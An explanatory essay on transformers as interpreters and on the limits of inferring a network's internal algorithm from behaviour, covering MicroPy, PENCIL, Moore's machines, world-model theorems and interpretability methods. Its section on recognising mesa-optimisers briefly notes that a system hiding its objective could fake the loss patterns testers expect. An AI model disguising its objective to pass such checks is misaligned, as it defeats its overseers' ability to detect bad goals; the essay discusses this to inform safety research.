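*CWM* (2025) describes a much larger model from Meta, whose training data included step-by-step traces of Python programs. The model can write out each line as the program reaches it, followed by the new values of the variables. On a benchmark of short Python functions, it predicted the output correctly about 88% of the time when it wrote the full trace, but only 58% when it had to give the result at once. Much of the computation evidently depends on the generation loop. Reasoning in ordinary English was 94% accurate but took more than twice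 as many tokens as the full trace.

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, studied where this kind of model fails. The model made no mistakes on chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other non-text data, with ten examples of each type. On text, its accuracy fell from 75% for chains of two operations to 25% for chains of five. Rahmani blames how the model splits text into tokens, since the same characters can become different tokens after a small edit.

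Rahmani also gave the model programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables, which is the cup problem in another form. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, mostly because it wrote down a command that was not in the program. When he supplied the correct command at each step, the model still had the right values after 128 shuffles in 90% of cases. If errors are independent, this implies an error rate of slightly less than 0.1% per step. At that rate, a run of 7,552 steps would finish without error only about once in 500 attempts.

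### MicroPy

The best evidence that training can produce an interpreter comes from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026). In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, they designed a small programming language, MicroPy, and trained a transformer to execute it. The prompt contains the program, and the model writes out the steps.

MicroPy has procedures, conditions, recursion and objects whose attributes can change. This is enough to express any computation, but the language has no built-in arithmetic. A binary number is represented as a chain of objects, each holding one digit, so a program that adds 47 and 38 has to include the steps for carrying.

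Each step is either a retrieval or a rewrite. A retrieval looks something up in the prompt, such as a procedure's definition or a variable's current value. A rewrite simplifies an expression by a fixed rule. For example, "if A then B else C" becomes B when A is true and C otherwise.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the process with two procedures, foo and bar, that each return whatever they receive. The program asks for foo(bar(obj1)), where obj1 is an object. MicroPy gives every expression a name, so the prompt defines Exp1 as bar(obj1), Exp2 as foo(Exp1), and Exp3 and Exp4, the bodies of foo and bar, as "look up x". Leaving out the steps that record changes to objects, the evaluation goes like this:

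| Step | What the model does | Expression afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves the definition of Exp2 | foo(Exp1) |
| 2 | Retrieves the definition of Exp1 | foo(bar(obj1)) |
| 3 | Retrieves the definition of bar and sets x to obj1 | foo(Exp4), with x = obj1 |
| 4 | Retrieves the definition of Exp4 | foo(look up x), with x = obj1 |
| 5 | Retrieves the value of x | foo(obj1) |
| 6 | Does the same for foo | obj1 |

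*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) introduced software of the same name to stop finished working from filling up a model's context. The model writes one marker to open a piece of working, another to separate the working from its result, and a third to close it. When the third marker appears, the software, which is separate from the model, deletes the working and all three markers and keeps the result. Ordinary programs discard the temporary data of a finished function call in much the same way. When working on part of an expression, the model writes only the replacement for that part rather than copying out the whole expression each time, and PENCIL removes the old part.

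In one type of logic problem with ten variables, PENCIL cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. Yang and colleagues proved that PENCIL's context needs to grow only with the memory a computation uses, not with the number of steps it takes.

Xu and colleagues' transformer has 59.5 million weights, ten layers and a context of 4,096 tokens. It trained for about a week on eight GPUs, entirely on randomly generated programs with traces of at most 128 lines. The test programs were ones that people had written for a purpose:

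| Task | Test programs | Longest trace, in lines |
|---|---|---|
| Copy binary digits | 9 | 422 |
| Flip binary digits | 9 | 572 |
| Add | 9 | 2,365 |
| Multiply | 9 | 7,552 |
| Check a solution to a logic problem | 36 | 628 |
| Solve a logic problem | 180 | 5,020 |

The model predicted every token correctly in all 224,708 steps. It could not have done this by recalling familiar answers, as a chatbot may do with 7 × 8, because it was trained only on random MicroPy programs and had to get every intermediate step right as well as the answer.

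The 252 test programs are only six procedures applied to inputs of different sizes. The longest trace is about 60 times longer than any in training, but PENCIL deletes finished work, so the model never had to read more than 2,197 tokens at a time. Later steps therefore need not be harder than early ones, as Xu and colleagues point out. They also report only one training run.

The model's reliability also depends on which patterns its designers included in the training data. An earlier version was trained on programs in which every procedure took arguments. It failed a test program with 3,544 steps because it got 7 tokens wrong, all near calls to procedures without arguments. In another experiment with less varied training data, the model wrote one object's name in place of another's when copying a list of 52 changes to objects, though the output still looked well formed. Xu and colleagues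 added both patterns to the final training data, which fixed these examples, but it is unclear how many other gaps remain.

Even so, this is strong evidence for the fourth claim, that a network can be an interpreter, at least for one small language and programs that fit in the context. The model carries out new programs given in its input, in combinations absent from training. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The model performs a search when it runs the program for solving logic problems, which tries out possible solutions, but the search procedure comes from the prompt, whereas a mesa-optimiser's is learned in training and stored in its weights.

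Xu and colleagues did not look at the model's activations. The model may find the current value of x by using attention to pick out the latest entry, much as the hand-built interpreters do, or it may combine several heuristics that happened to agree in every test. The visible trace shows the order of the steps but not how the network computes any of them, and the same is true of the traces and outputs in the other studies.

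### The model or the pair

None of these systems runs a long program with the model alone. Even the generation loop is separate software. Researchers often call such software a scaffold, and its role ranges from deleting old text to carrying out the entire program.

The "neural computer" that Meijer proposes in *Virtual Machinations* is near the far end of this range, with most of the computing done outside the network. A language model chooses which tool to use next, and outside software runs the tool and stores the result under a name. The model usually sees only the name, because a model that sees a surprising value may change it. In one of Meijer's examples, a weather tool returns 10,000°F and the model reports 100°F.

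*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) argues that claims about a transformer's computing power should specify how the system manages its context. If the scaffold can run Python, the whole system can compute anything a computer can, whatever the transformer does. If the scaffold only replaces old text with a summary, as coding agents often do, the system has a fixed amount of memory however long the input is. The paper also objects that many universality theorems let the context or the numerical precision grow with the problem, and so describe a series of ever larger transformers, while a deployed model has one fixed size.

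A system's universality can depend on small details of the scaffold. In Schuurmans and colleagues' system, 16 of the 2,027 rules output two symbols instead of one. Without them, each step would delete one symbol and add one, so the queue could never grow beyond the length of the input.

One way to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's is to leave the scaffold unchanged and ask what is the simplest thing that could replace the model. If the scaffold can run Python, a few lines of code that pass the program along would be enough. In the Lag system, a lookup table would be enough. With PENCIL, the replacement would have to find definitions in the prompt, keep track of variables and apply all of MicroPy's rules, so it would have to be a MicroPy interpreter. PENCIL itself only deletes text between markers and never determines what a program does next.

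It is therefore fair to call the trained transformer the interpreter, and the transformer and PENCIL together the computer. Without PENCIL, many test programs would have overflowed the 4,096-token context before they finished. Even with PENCIL, the definitions and all unfinished work must fit in the context. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's deletion rule with a separate memory store. This eases the limit by moving more of the computer outside the network.

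## What behaviour alone cannot show

Xu and colleagues' transformer executed every step of its test programs correctly, but nobody has worked out how it computed any step. A much simpler task, finding the parity of a string of bits, shows why correct answers don't determine which method produced them, and when they rule some methods out. Parity is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s and even otherwise, so 1011 has odd parity and 1001 has even parity.

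One way to tell whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s is to look up the answer in a table. For strings of up to three bits, the table needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 entries, including one for the empty string. A two-state machine can work out the same answers by rule. It starts in the state "even", changes state at every 1, ignores every 0, and reports its final state. The table and the machine agree on all 15 strings, so no test within that range can tell them apart. The table has no entries for four-bit strings. If it answers "even" whenever an entry is missing, it gets 1001 right by luck and 1011 wrong.

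For strings of up to 20 bits, the table needs 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 entries, while the machine needs only two states. Behaviour therefore becomes evidence about the method once we know how much a device can store. A device with room for 100,000 entries can hold answers for less than a tenth of the 1,048,576 strings that are exactly 20 bits long. If it guesses the rest, it will be right about 55% of the time, and its chance of getting 20 randomly chosen strings right is below one in 100,000. If a device of that size passes the test, it is almost certainly not just looking up answers.

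The network could still be using any of several other methods, such as counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd, or finding the parity of each half of the string and combining the results. These methods all fit easily into the available space and give the right answer for every string, so neither the size limit nor more testing can show which one the network uses.

### Experiments on a sealed machine

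In his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs, without opening it. Each of his machines has a finite number of states. The machine's current state determines its output, and the current state and the next input together determine the next state.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines. Some other machine would always have produced the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment.

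A finite set of tests can be enough if the number of states has a known limit. In the modern form of the result, if two machines with m and n states give different answers on any string, they do so on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. The parity machine has two states. So if a sealed machine has at most three states and gives the right parity for all 15 strings of up to three bits, it must be right for strings of any length. The table is not a counterexample, because a machine that reads a string bit by bit and looks it up this way needs a separate state for every entry.

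Even a perfect match on every possible input does not show which states the machine actually has. A four-state machine could count 1s from 0 to 3, return to 0, and output only whether the count is odd. No input would distinguish it from the two-state machine that tracks only whether the count is odd or even. Moore showed that, for machines that can get from any state to any other, behaviour determines the smallest machine that could produce it, apart from the names of the states, but the machine in the box may be larger. Opening the box would reveal any extra states, though more than one description of the machine might still fit.

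An experiment can also destroy the information it was meant to reveal. Moore proved that if a machine's design is known and no two of its states behave identically, some experiment will always determine which state it ends up in. But for some such machines, no single experiment can determine the starting state, because every possible first input sends two different states to the same next state.

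A neural network that runs in a loop with fixed memory and numerical precision is also a finite machine. But 100 activations of 16 bits each can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ combinations of values, so the theorem would require test strings of about that many symbols.

### A table that holds a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block extended the idea of a lookup table to conversation. He was arguing against the view, which he associated with the Turing test, that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a person might type.

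Block imagines that programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible, and store them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it searches again using all three sentences so far, and so on. The replies are always sensible, but Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

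The table would be impossibly large. Block considers an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for the hour. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition. A defender could change the definition to require sensible replies without an explosion in the resources used. Block answers that this change concedes his point, because it places a condition on the internal process. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes his conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

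Block's question is about intelligence, but the figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ is also useful evidence about how an actual chatbot works. It shows that a system that can converse for an hour on any subject is not looking up whole conversations. The system may still use a mixture of methods. Block suggests combining a smaller store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords. Such a mixture might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. Size limits are much less useful for ruling out such mixtures than for ruling out a complete table.

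### Right answers without the steps

Some fully general methods don't follow the steps one would expect. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how a transformer with a few layers can track a finite-state machine through a long input. The obvious design would use one layer for each input symbol. They call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the input length.

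The two-state machine reads the string 10110010 in eight steps. A shortcut can instead find the parities of the four pairs at the same time, giving 1, 0, 0, 1 (with 1 for odd). It then combines these in pairs to get 1 and 1, and combines those to get 0, so the string is even. That takes three rounds, and 128 bits would take seven. Most of the intermediate results are not states of the two-state machine. The result for the last pair, for example, means that "10" changes the state, whatever the state was before.

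This works for any finite machine, because two successive updates can be combined into one. It even works for tracking five cups, since two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of shuffles, so this is consistent with the expectation that no fixed number of layers is enough for arbitrarily long lists.

Parity also has a shorter shortcut, which uses only one layer. Attention gives every bit the same weight, so it computes the fraction of 1s, here 4/8. The feed-forward part converts this fraction to a count and determines whether the count is odd.

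Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track the states of 19 machines, using strings of 100 symbols. The models saw at most a million strings, out of about 10³⁰ possible ones for a two-symbol alphabet, so they could not have succeeded by memorising. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new strings of the same kind. Training was unstable, and many runs did worse.

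On parity, the transformers' accuracy fell when the test strings contained unusually many or few 1s. About 99.8% of random 100-bit strings have between 35 and 65 of them, and a string with 80 would almost certainly not appear among a million. A model that counts the 1s and looks up whether the total is odd would therefore have had little or no training on such totals. The two-state machine keeps no count, so it would do equally well on all strings. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, did remain perfect. The transformers also failed on strings longer than those in training, though they improved greatly when Liu and colleagues trained them to write out intermediate states.

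Behaviour can help to identify the mechanism here, because tests can vary the number of 1s, which matters to one proposed method and not to another. Liu and colleagues present counting only as a possible explanation. The pattern of errors is strong evidence against a two-state machine, but a collection of heuristics fitted to typical strings could fail on the same strings.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

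Tests of parity are never complete, because a tester can always try a longer string. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose behaviour can be examined in full. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces one picture, which shows all of the network's behaviour.

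Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 images and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated the images and gradually made them larger. Visitors did not have to aim for a particular picture, and one line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The pictures the two networks produce look identical.

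The two networks are very different inside. Every neuron also has a value at each pixel, so Kumar and colleagues could draw a picture for each one. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons form a disorderly patchwork, and the two halves don't become symmetrical until the output layer.

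Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, varying some weights changed the skull in orderly ways, such as opening the mouth or closing one eye. In the copy, varying a weight distorted the skull in ways that had no apparent meaning. The researchers chose the sweeps most favourable to each network, and published all the others as well.

They call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one part could do, such as generating each half of the skull separately. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce this kind of organisation, possibly in large language models too. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference in causal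 terms: two representations can be equivalent under observation but differ under intervention.

One objection to the comparison is that the copy might look disorderly only because single neurons are the wrong units, and combinations of neurons might reveal a tidier structure. Kumar and colleagues tried a standard method for finding such combinations, and changed many weights together in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised, and the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways. These results make the objection less likely to be right, though some other combination could still reveal a tidier structure.

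A single picture is also a very small task. A network trained on thousands of skull images might find it easier to represent symmetry once and reuse it. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest testing it in future work. They can't say exactly why the Picbreeder network is so orderly. Human choices, gradual growth and the order in which features appeared may all have contributed. An earlier study used the same evolutionary algorithm with fixed target images and got more bloated networks, which suggests that the lack of a target was important.

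If the picture of the skull is right, the internals don't matter to someone who wants only that picture. Kumar and colleagues argue that they matter for producing variations and for learning new things, and the weight changes support this for small modifications of these networks. The evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 got both right. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, the improvement could mean that GPT-4 uses one method for all objects, or that it has separate methods that cover more cases.

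### What competence requires

Several theorems appear to show that behaviour reveals much more than this. The oldest is from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that controls a system, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. If the title were literally true, good control would show that the regulator contains a model of the system.

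Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby treat this policy as a model of the system. But the policy may assign the same action to every state, in which case it contains no information about how the states differ.

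More recent theorems require competence in a wide range of conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision, which does not affect the environment. For example, it decides whether to wear boots, which are useful only on wet ground. Someone then stops the rain, turns on a sprinkler or covers the ground, and the agent knows about the change. If the agent adapts well to every such change and to random mixtures of them, its decisions reveal what affects the wetness of the ground, and how strongly. Richens and Everitt prove this by adjusting the mixtures until the agent's best decision switches, then calculating the probabilities from the switching points.

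This recovers the full causal model of everything that influences an optimal agent's success. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causes. The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and it excludes a few finely balanced cases in which some cause never affects the average result.

Richens and colleagues extend the approach to agents that act repeatedly and change their surroundings. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and reach any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent is given goals of up to n steps. For each goal, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

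The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can succeed in one of two ways: by making a first move that commits it to at most k openings in 100 pulls, or by making a different first move that commits it to more than k. An agent that is good at such goals will choose whichever is more likely. If its choice switches when k is about 70, the door opens roughly 70% of the time. Repeating this for every action and state produces a complete table of what leads to what. If the true probability of an outcome is P, the error in the estimate is at most

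√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 with goals of 51 steps and about 0.03 with goals of 501 steps. The agent may know little about rare events, because the error can be large compared with a small P. If it can handle only goals that it must achieve with its next action, its behaviour need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this line of work for decisions under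 uncertainty.

These results are strong evidence that a system needs information about how its environment works to handle many long tasks. They don't show how the system stores or uses that information. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that an agent's policy encodes a model of its environment, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem would apply even to an enormous table that listed the best action for every situation and goal.

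The 2,097,151-entry parity table contains the information needed to build the two-state machine, since anyone could work out the machine's rule from the table's answers. But the table doesn't simulate the machine, because it doesn't have two states or switch between them.

### Recognising a mesa-optimiser from outside

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser by the search it runs internally, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a network is one. Suppose a network receives a polynomial and must output the number between 0 and 1 at which the polynomial is highest. It might search by trying many numbers and keeping the best, or it might have learned rules that go straight from the coefficients to a good answer.

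In online discussions of mesa-optimisation, people have suggested ways to use a network's losses, which measure how far its answers fall short, to tell whether it runs a search or relies on heuristics. One suggestion is to compare its losses on easy inputs with its losses on inputs that seem to require a search. A network of heuristics should do much worse on the hard inputs, while a searcher might do about equally well on both. This could be useful evidence, but it requires knowing which inputs are hard for heuristics nobody has identified. A real search may also do badly on hard inputs if it has time for only a few candidates.

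Another suggestion is to look for signs of search in the whole distribution of losses. Suppose a network without search produces losses that follow a known distribution, where a loss exceeds t with probability S(t). If a network instead generates n independent candidates of the same quality and keeps the best, its loss is the smallest of n draws from that distribution, which exceeds t with probability S(t)ⁿ. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, this changes the curve from 1 − t to (1 − t)ⁿ, which has a visibly different shape.

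The test fails when losses are exponentially distributed. Here S(t) = e^(−λt), where a larger λ means a better model, and the smallest of n draws gives e^(−nλt). A model without search would produce the same distribution if its λ were n times larger. The test fails for the whole Weibull family, which includes the exponential, because taking the minimum changes only the distribution's scale.

The test also relies on the network choosing candidates by the loss that the tester measures. A mesa-optimiser with a different objective would choose the candidate that scores best on that objective, which may not be the one with the smallest measured loss. The test is therefore least reliable for the systems that most worry safety researchers. A system hiding its objective could even produce the losses that testers expect from a harmless one.

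Any set of results on a finite test could come from a table of stored answers, so a distribution of losses cannot prove that a search took place. It can make one explanation more plausible than another if the tester also knows the network's size, number of layers and training data. Response time within a single forward pass adds no evidence, because a standard transformer does the same amount of computation on easy and hard inputs of equal length. A language model's account of how it found an answer is unreliable, because it sometimes describes a method the model didn't use.

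The theorem on long-horizon goals doesn't establish how a network chooses its actions, because the network may encode accurate information about its environment and still act from learned habits. Behaviour can sometimes reveal a bad goal without revealing the mechanism behind it, as when the maze-running system heads for the red furniture.

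## How claims about internal algorithms are tested

To find out whether a network searches, counts or looks up its answers, researchers have to examine its activations. They can record every activation and change any of them partway through a forward pass, but the results are hard to interpret.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, describes a network with only three neurons, which is enough to show the main pitfalls. The network outputs the same number it receives. The first and third neurons both copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second neuron's activation plus the third's, so the first neuron has no effect on it. An input of 1 therefore gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and the output 2 × 0 + 1 = 1.

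### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Probing can show that the activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could recover the input perfectly from a neuron that has no effect on the network's output.

Geiger, Harding and Icard set three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, which is the only condition a probe tests. The system must also use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property.

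A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. For example, it could calculate whether two input bits are equal from the raw input alone. Researchers therefore often restrict probes to weighted sums. No weighted sum of two bits can separate equal pairs from unequal ones with a single threshold. If such a probe fails on the input but succeeds on a later layer, the network has at least made the answer easier to read.

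A component's activity can also track something that the component has little to do with. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor whose design is completely known. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up three video games. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five transistors shown in the paper is directly related to pixel brightness, although brain cells that behaved the same way might be mistaken for brightness detectors. Jonas and Kording think the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

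They also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six signals. Some of these matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but finding them didn't explain how the processor carries out an instruction.

### Removing parts

In ablation, researchers replace an activation with an uninformative value, such as 0, and check whether the output changes. In the three-neuron network, setting the first neuron to 0 has no effect, while setting the third to 0 makes every output 0. The output therefore depends on the third neuron, although ablation does not establish what that neuron does.

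Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The rest were necessary for only one or two games. They belong to general-purpose components such as adders, which not every game needed, but a careless researcher might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing parts would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation.

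Ablation can also miss parts that matter. If two neurons both store the carry in a sum, removing either one may change nothing.

Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections thought to produce some behaviour. They leave the circuit alone, replace the signals from everything else, and measure how closely the output matches that of the intact network. The closeness of the match is called faithfulness. The replacements can be zeros, averages over many inputs, or activations from another input (resampling).

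The choice of replacement values can strongly affect which circuit scores higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took circuits that other researchers had identified in language models and made variants of the same size by exchanging some of the parts. They then compared circuits in pairs, checking whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also did better on new prompts. In one task, a model must complete a range of years with a final year later than the first. On this task, the worse circuit got the higher score in 4.4% of pairs with resampling, 6.2% with averages and 53.4% with zeros, which is about what chance would give.

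Resampling had an advantage in this comparison, because Geng and colleagues also used it to measure performance on the new prompts. Even so, it gave the worse circuit the higher score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on which of four automated methods had found the circuits. They attribute these errors to parts inside the circuit receiving signals they would not get in normal operation. When they restored some of the normal signals in 100 selected cases of persistent error, the ranking reversed in 96.

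### Swapping parts

An interchange intervention tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace some of its activations with those copied from a run on another input, the source. They then check whether the output matches what the algorithm predicts.

The example algorithm is a miniature circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard that is small enough to test by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1. It computes a result for each of the two pairs and outputs "yes" if the results match.

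The first layer of the corresponding network has four neurons:

relu(a − b), relu(b − a), relu(c − d), relu(d − c).

The first two add up to p, which is 0 if a and b are the same and 1 if they differ. The last two add up to q, which does the same for c and d. The second layer computes relu(p − q), relu(q − p), p and q, and the output is

y = relu[ relu(p − q) + relu(q − p) − 0.99p − 0.99q ].

The answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is positive.

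Geiger, Harding and Icard's paper prints the last two weights as 0.99, without the minus signs, but the example doesn't work that way. If both pairs differed, y would be 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer "no". The example comes from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, whose formula does subtract both terms. With the minus signs, all four cases come out right:

| a and b | c and d | p | q | Sum before the last relu | Answer |
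|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | yes |

The weights can't be exactly −1, because the two middle sums would then be 0 and the network would always answer "yes".

Suppose the base is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0, 0, 0. The first two neurons should store the algorithm's first result, so the intervention copies their values from the source.

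| Run | First-layer activations | p | q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Base with the source's first two neurons | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The algorithm makes the same prediction, because its first judgement changes to "different" and now agrees with its second, which was already "different". Neither original run answered "yes", so the intervention can't have just copied the source's answer. There are 512 such swaps (16 bases, 16 sources and two judgements), and the network passes them all because each leads to one of the four cases in the first table.

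### Causal scrubbing

A swap of this kind tests whether the output changes when it should under the proposed algorithm. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing, which tests whether the output stays the same under changes that should be irrelevant to the algorithm. The researcher first states which features of the input each part of the network depends on, then replaces the activations of all the parts at once, using for each part a randomly chosen input that shares the features stated for it. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left out something the network uses.

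In the sameness network, for example, the hypothesis is that the first two neurons matter only because they indicate whether a and b differ. Their values are (0, 1) for an input beginning 0, 1 and (1, 0) for one beginning 1, 0. Swapping these pairs of values between the two inputs should not change either output, and it doesn't, because the next layer only adds the two values in each pair.

A hypothesis can get a perfect score and still be uninformative. If the hypothesis is only that every part of the network depends on the whole input, the replacement activations must come from an identical input, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes. The score therefore has to be judged together with how much is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

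### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction states what a complete match between a network and an algorithm would be. It treats both as sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. Call the network L and the algorithm H. An alignment map, τ, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i in an agreed set,

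τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i).

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm. In the sameness network, τ maps the first two neurons to "same" if their values are equal and "different" if not. It ignores the second layer, which has no counterpart in the algorithm.

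*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to test, so researchers must choose them. Researchers must also decide how complicated τ may be, because the theory sets no limit, and there is a proof that the test becomes almost uninformative if τ is unrestricted.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a network that computes "A and B" correctly for all four inputs. Four bases, four sources and two variables give 32 swaps. Six produce the wrong output, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. Eight of the 32 swap an input with itself, which changes nothing,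 so any network that does the task correctly passes them. Accuracy on the other 24 is 75%.

### Looking for variables spread over many neurons

A low score may only mean that the researcher looked for the variables in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with another network that computes "and". Its inputs, u and v, are 0 or 1, and it has two neurons:

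h₁ = 0.94u − 0.34v and h₂ = 0.34u + 0.94v.

The network answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right. If h₁ stands for u, copying h₁ from the source 1, 1 into the base 0, 1 should turn u into 1 and produce a "yes". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is "no". Two of the 32 swaps fail this way.

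The trouble is that each neuron mixes u and v. If the two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the network has rotated the point (u, v) by 20 degrees. Every swap succeeds if the researcher undoes this rotation to recover u and v, swaps one of them, and then reapplies the rotation.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to look for such a rotation. Training leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the rotation, so that swapping the chosen coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

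Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to a network they had trained on the sameness task, with lists of random numbers as the objects to compare. When they looked for the two judgements in groups of individual neurons in the first layer, the best accuracy was 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing. After rotation it reached 100%. The trained network therefore matched the same algorithm as the hand-built one, but only in rotated coordinates. The 100% is the best of three searches and was measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation, so it may be slightly too high.

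They also tested whether the supposed judgement was just a record of the objects. They looked for a part of the "a equals b" coordinates that identified the first object, and did no better than chance. The same check gave a different result for BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found what looked like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car", with 100% accuracy. But the variable split almost perfectly into a record of the first word and a record of the second. Despite the perfect score, the network had apparently stored both words at that point without yet comparing them.

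As a control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which can't do the sameness task. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take the results as confirmation that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure, but the rise in accuracy shows that, with enough neurons, a search can find directions that produce the desired outputs in a network that has learned nothing.

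### States the network never enters

Interventions can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. In the three-neuron network, an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 but replaces the value along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally with its value from the run on 5. The average of those two neurons is 0.5 for an input of 1 and 2.5 for an input of 5, so the intervention adds 2 to each and produces (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

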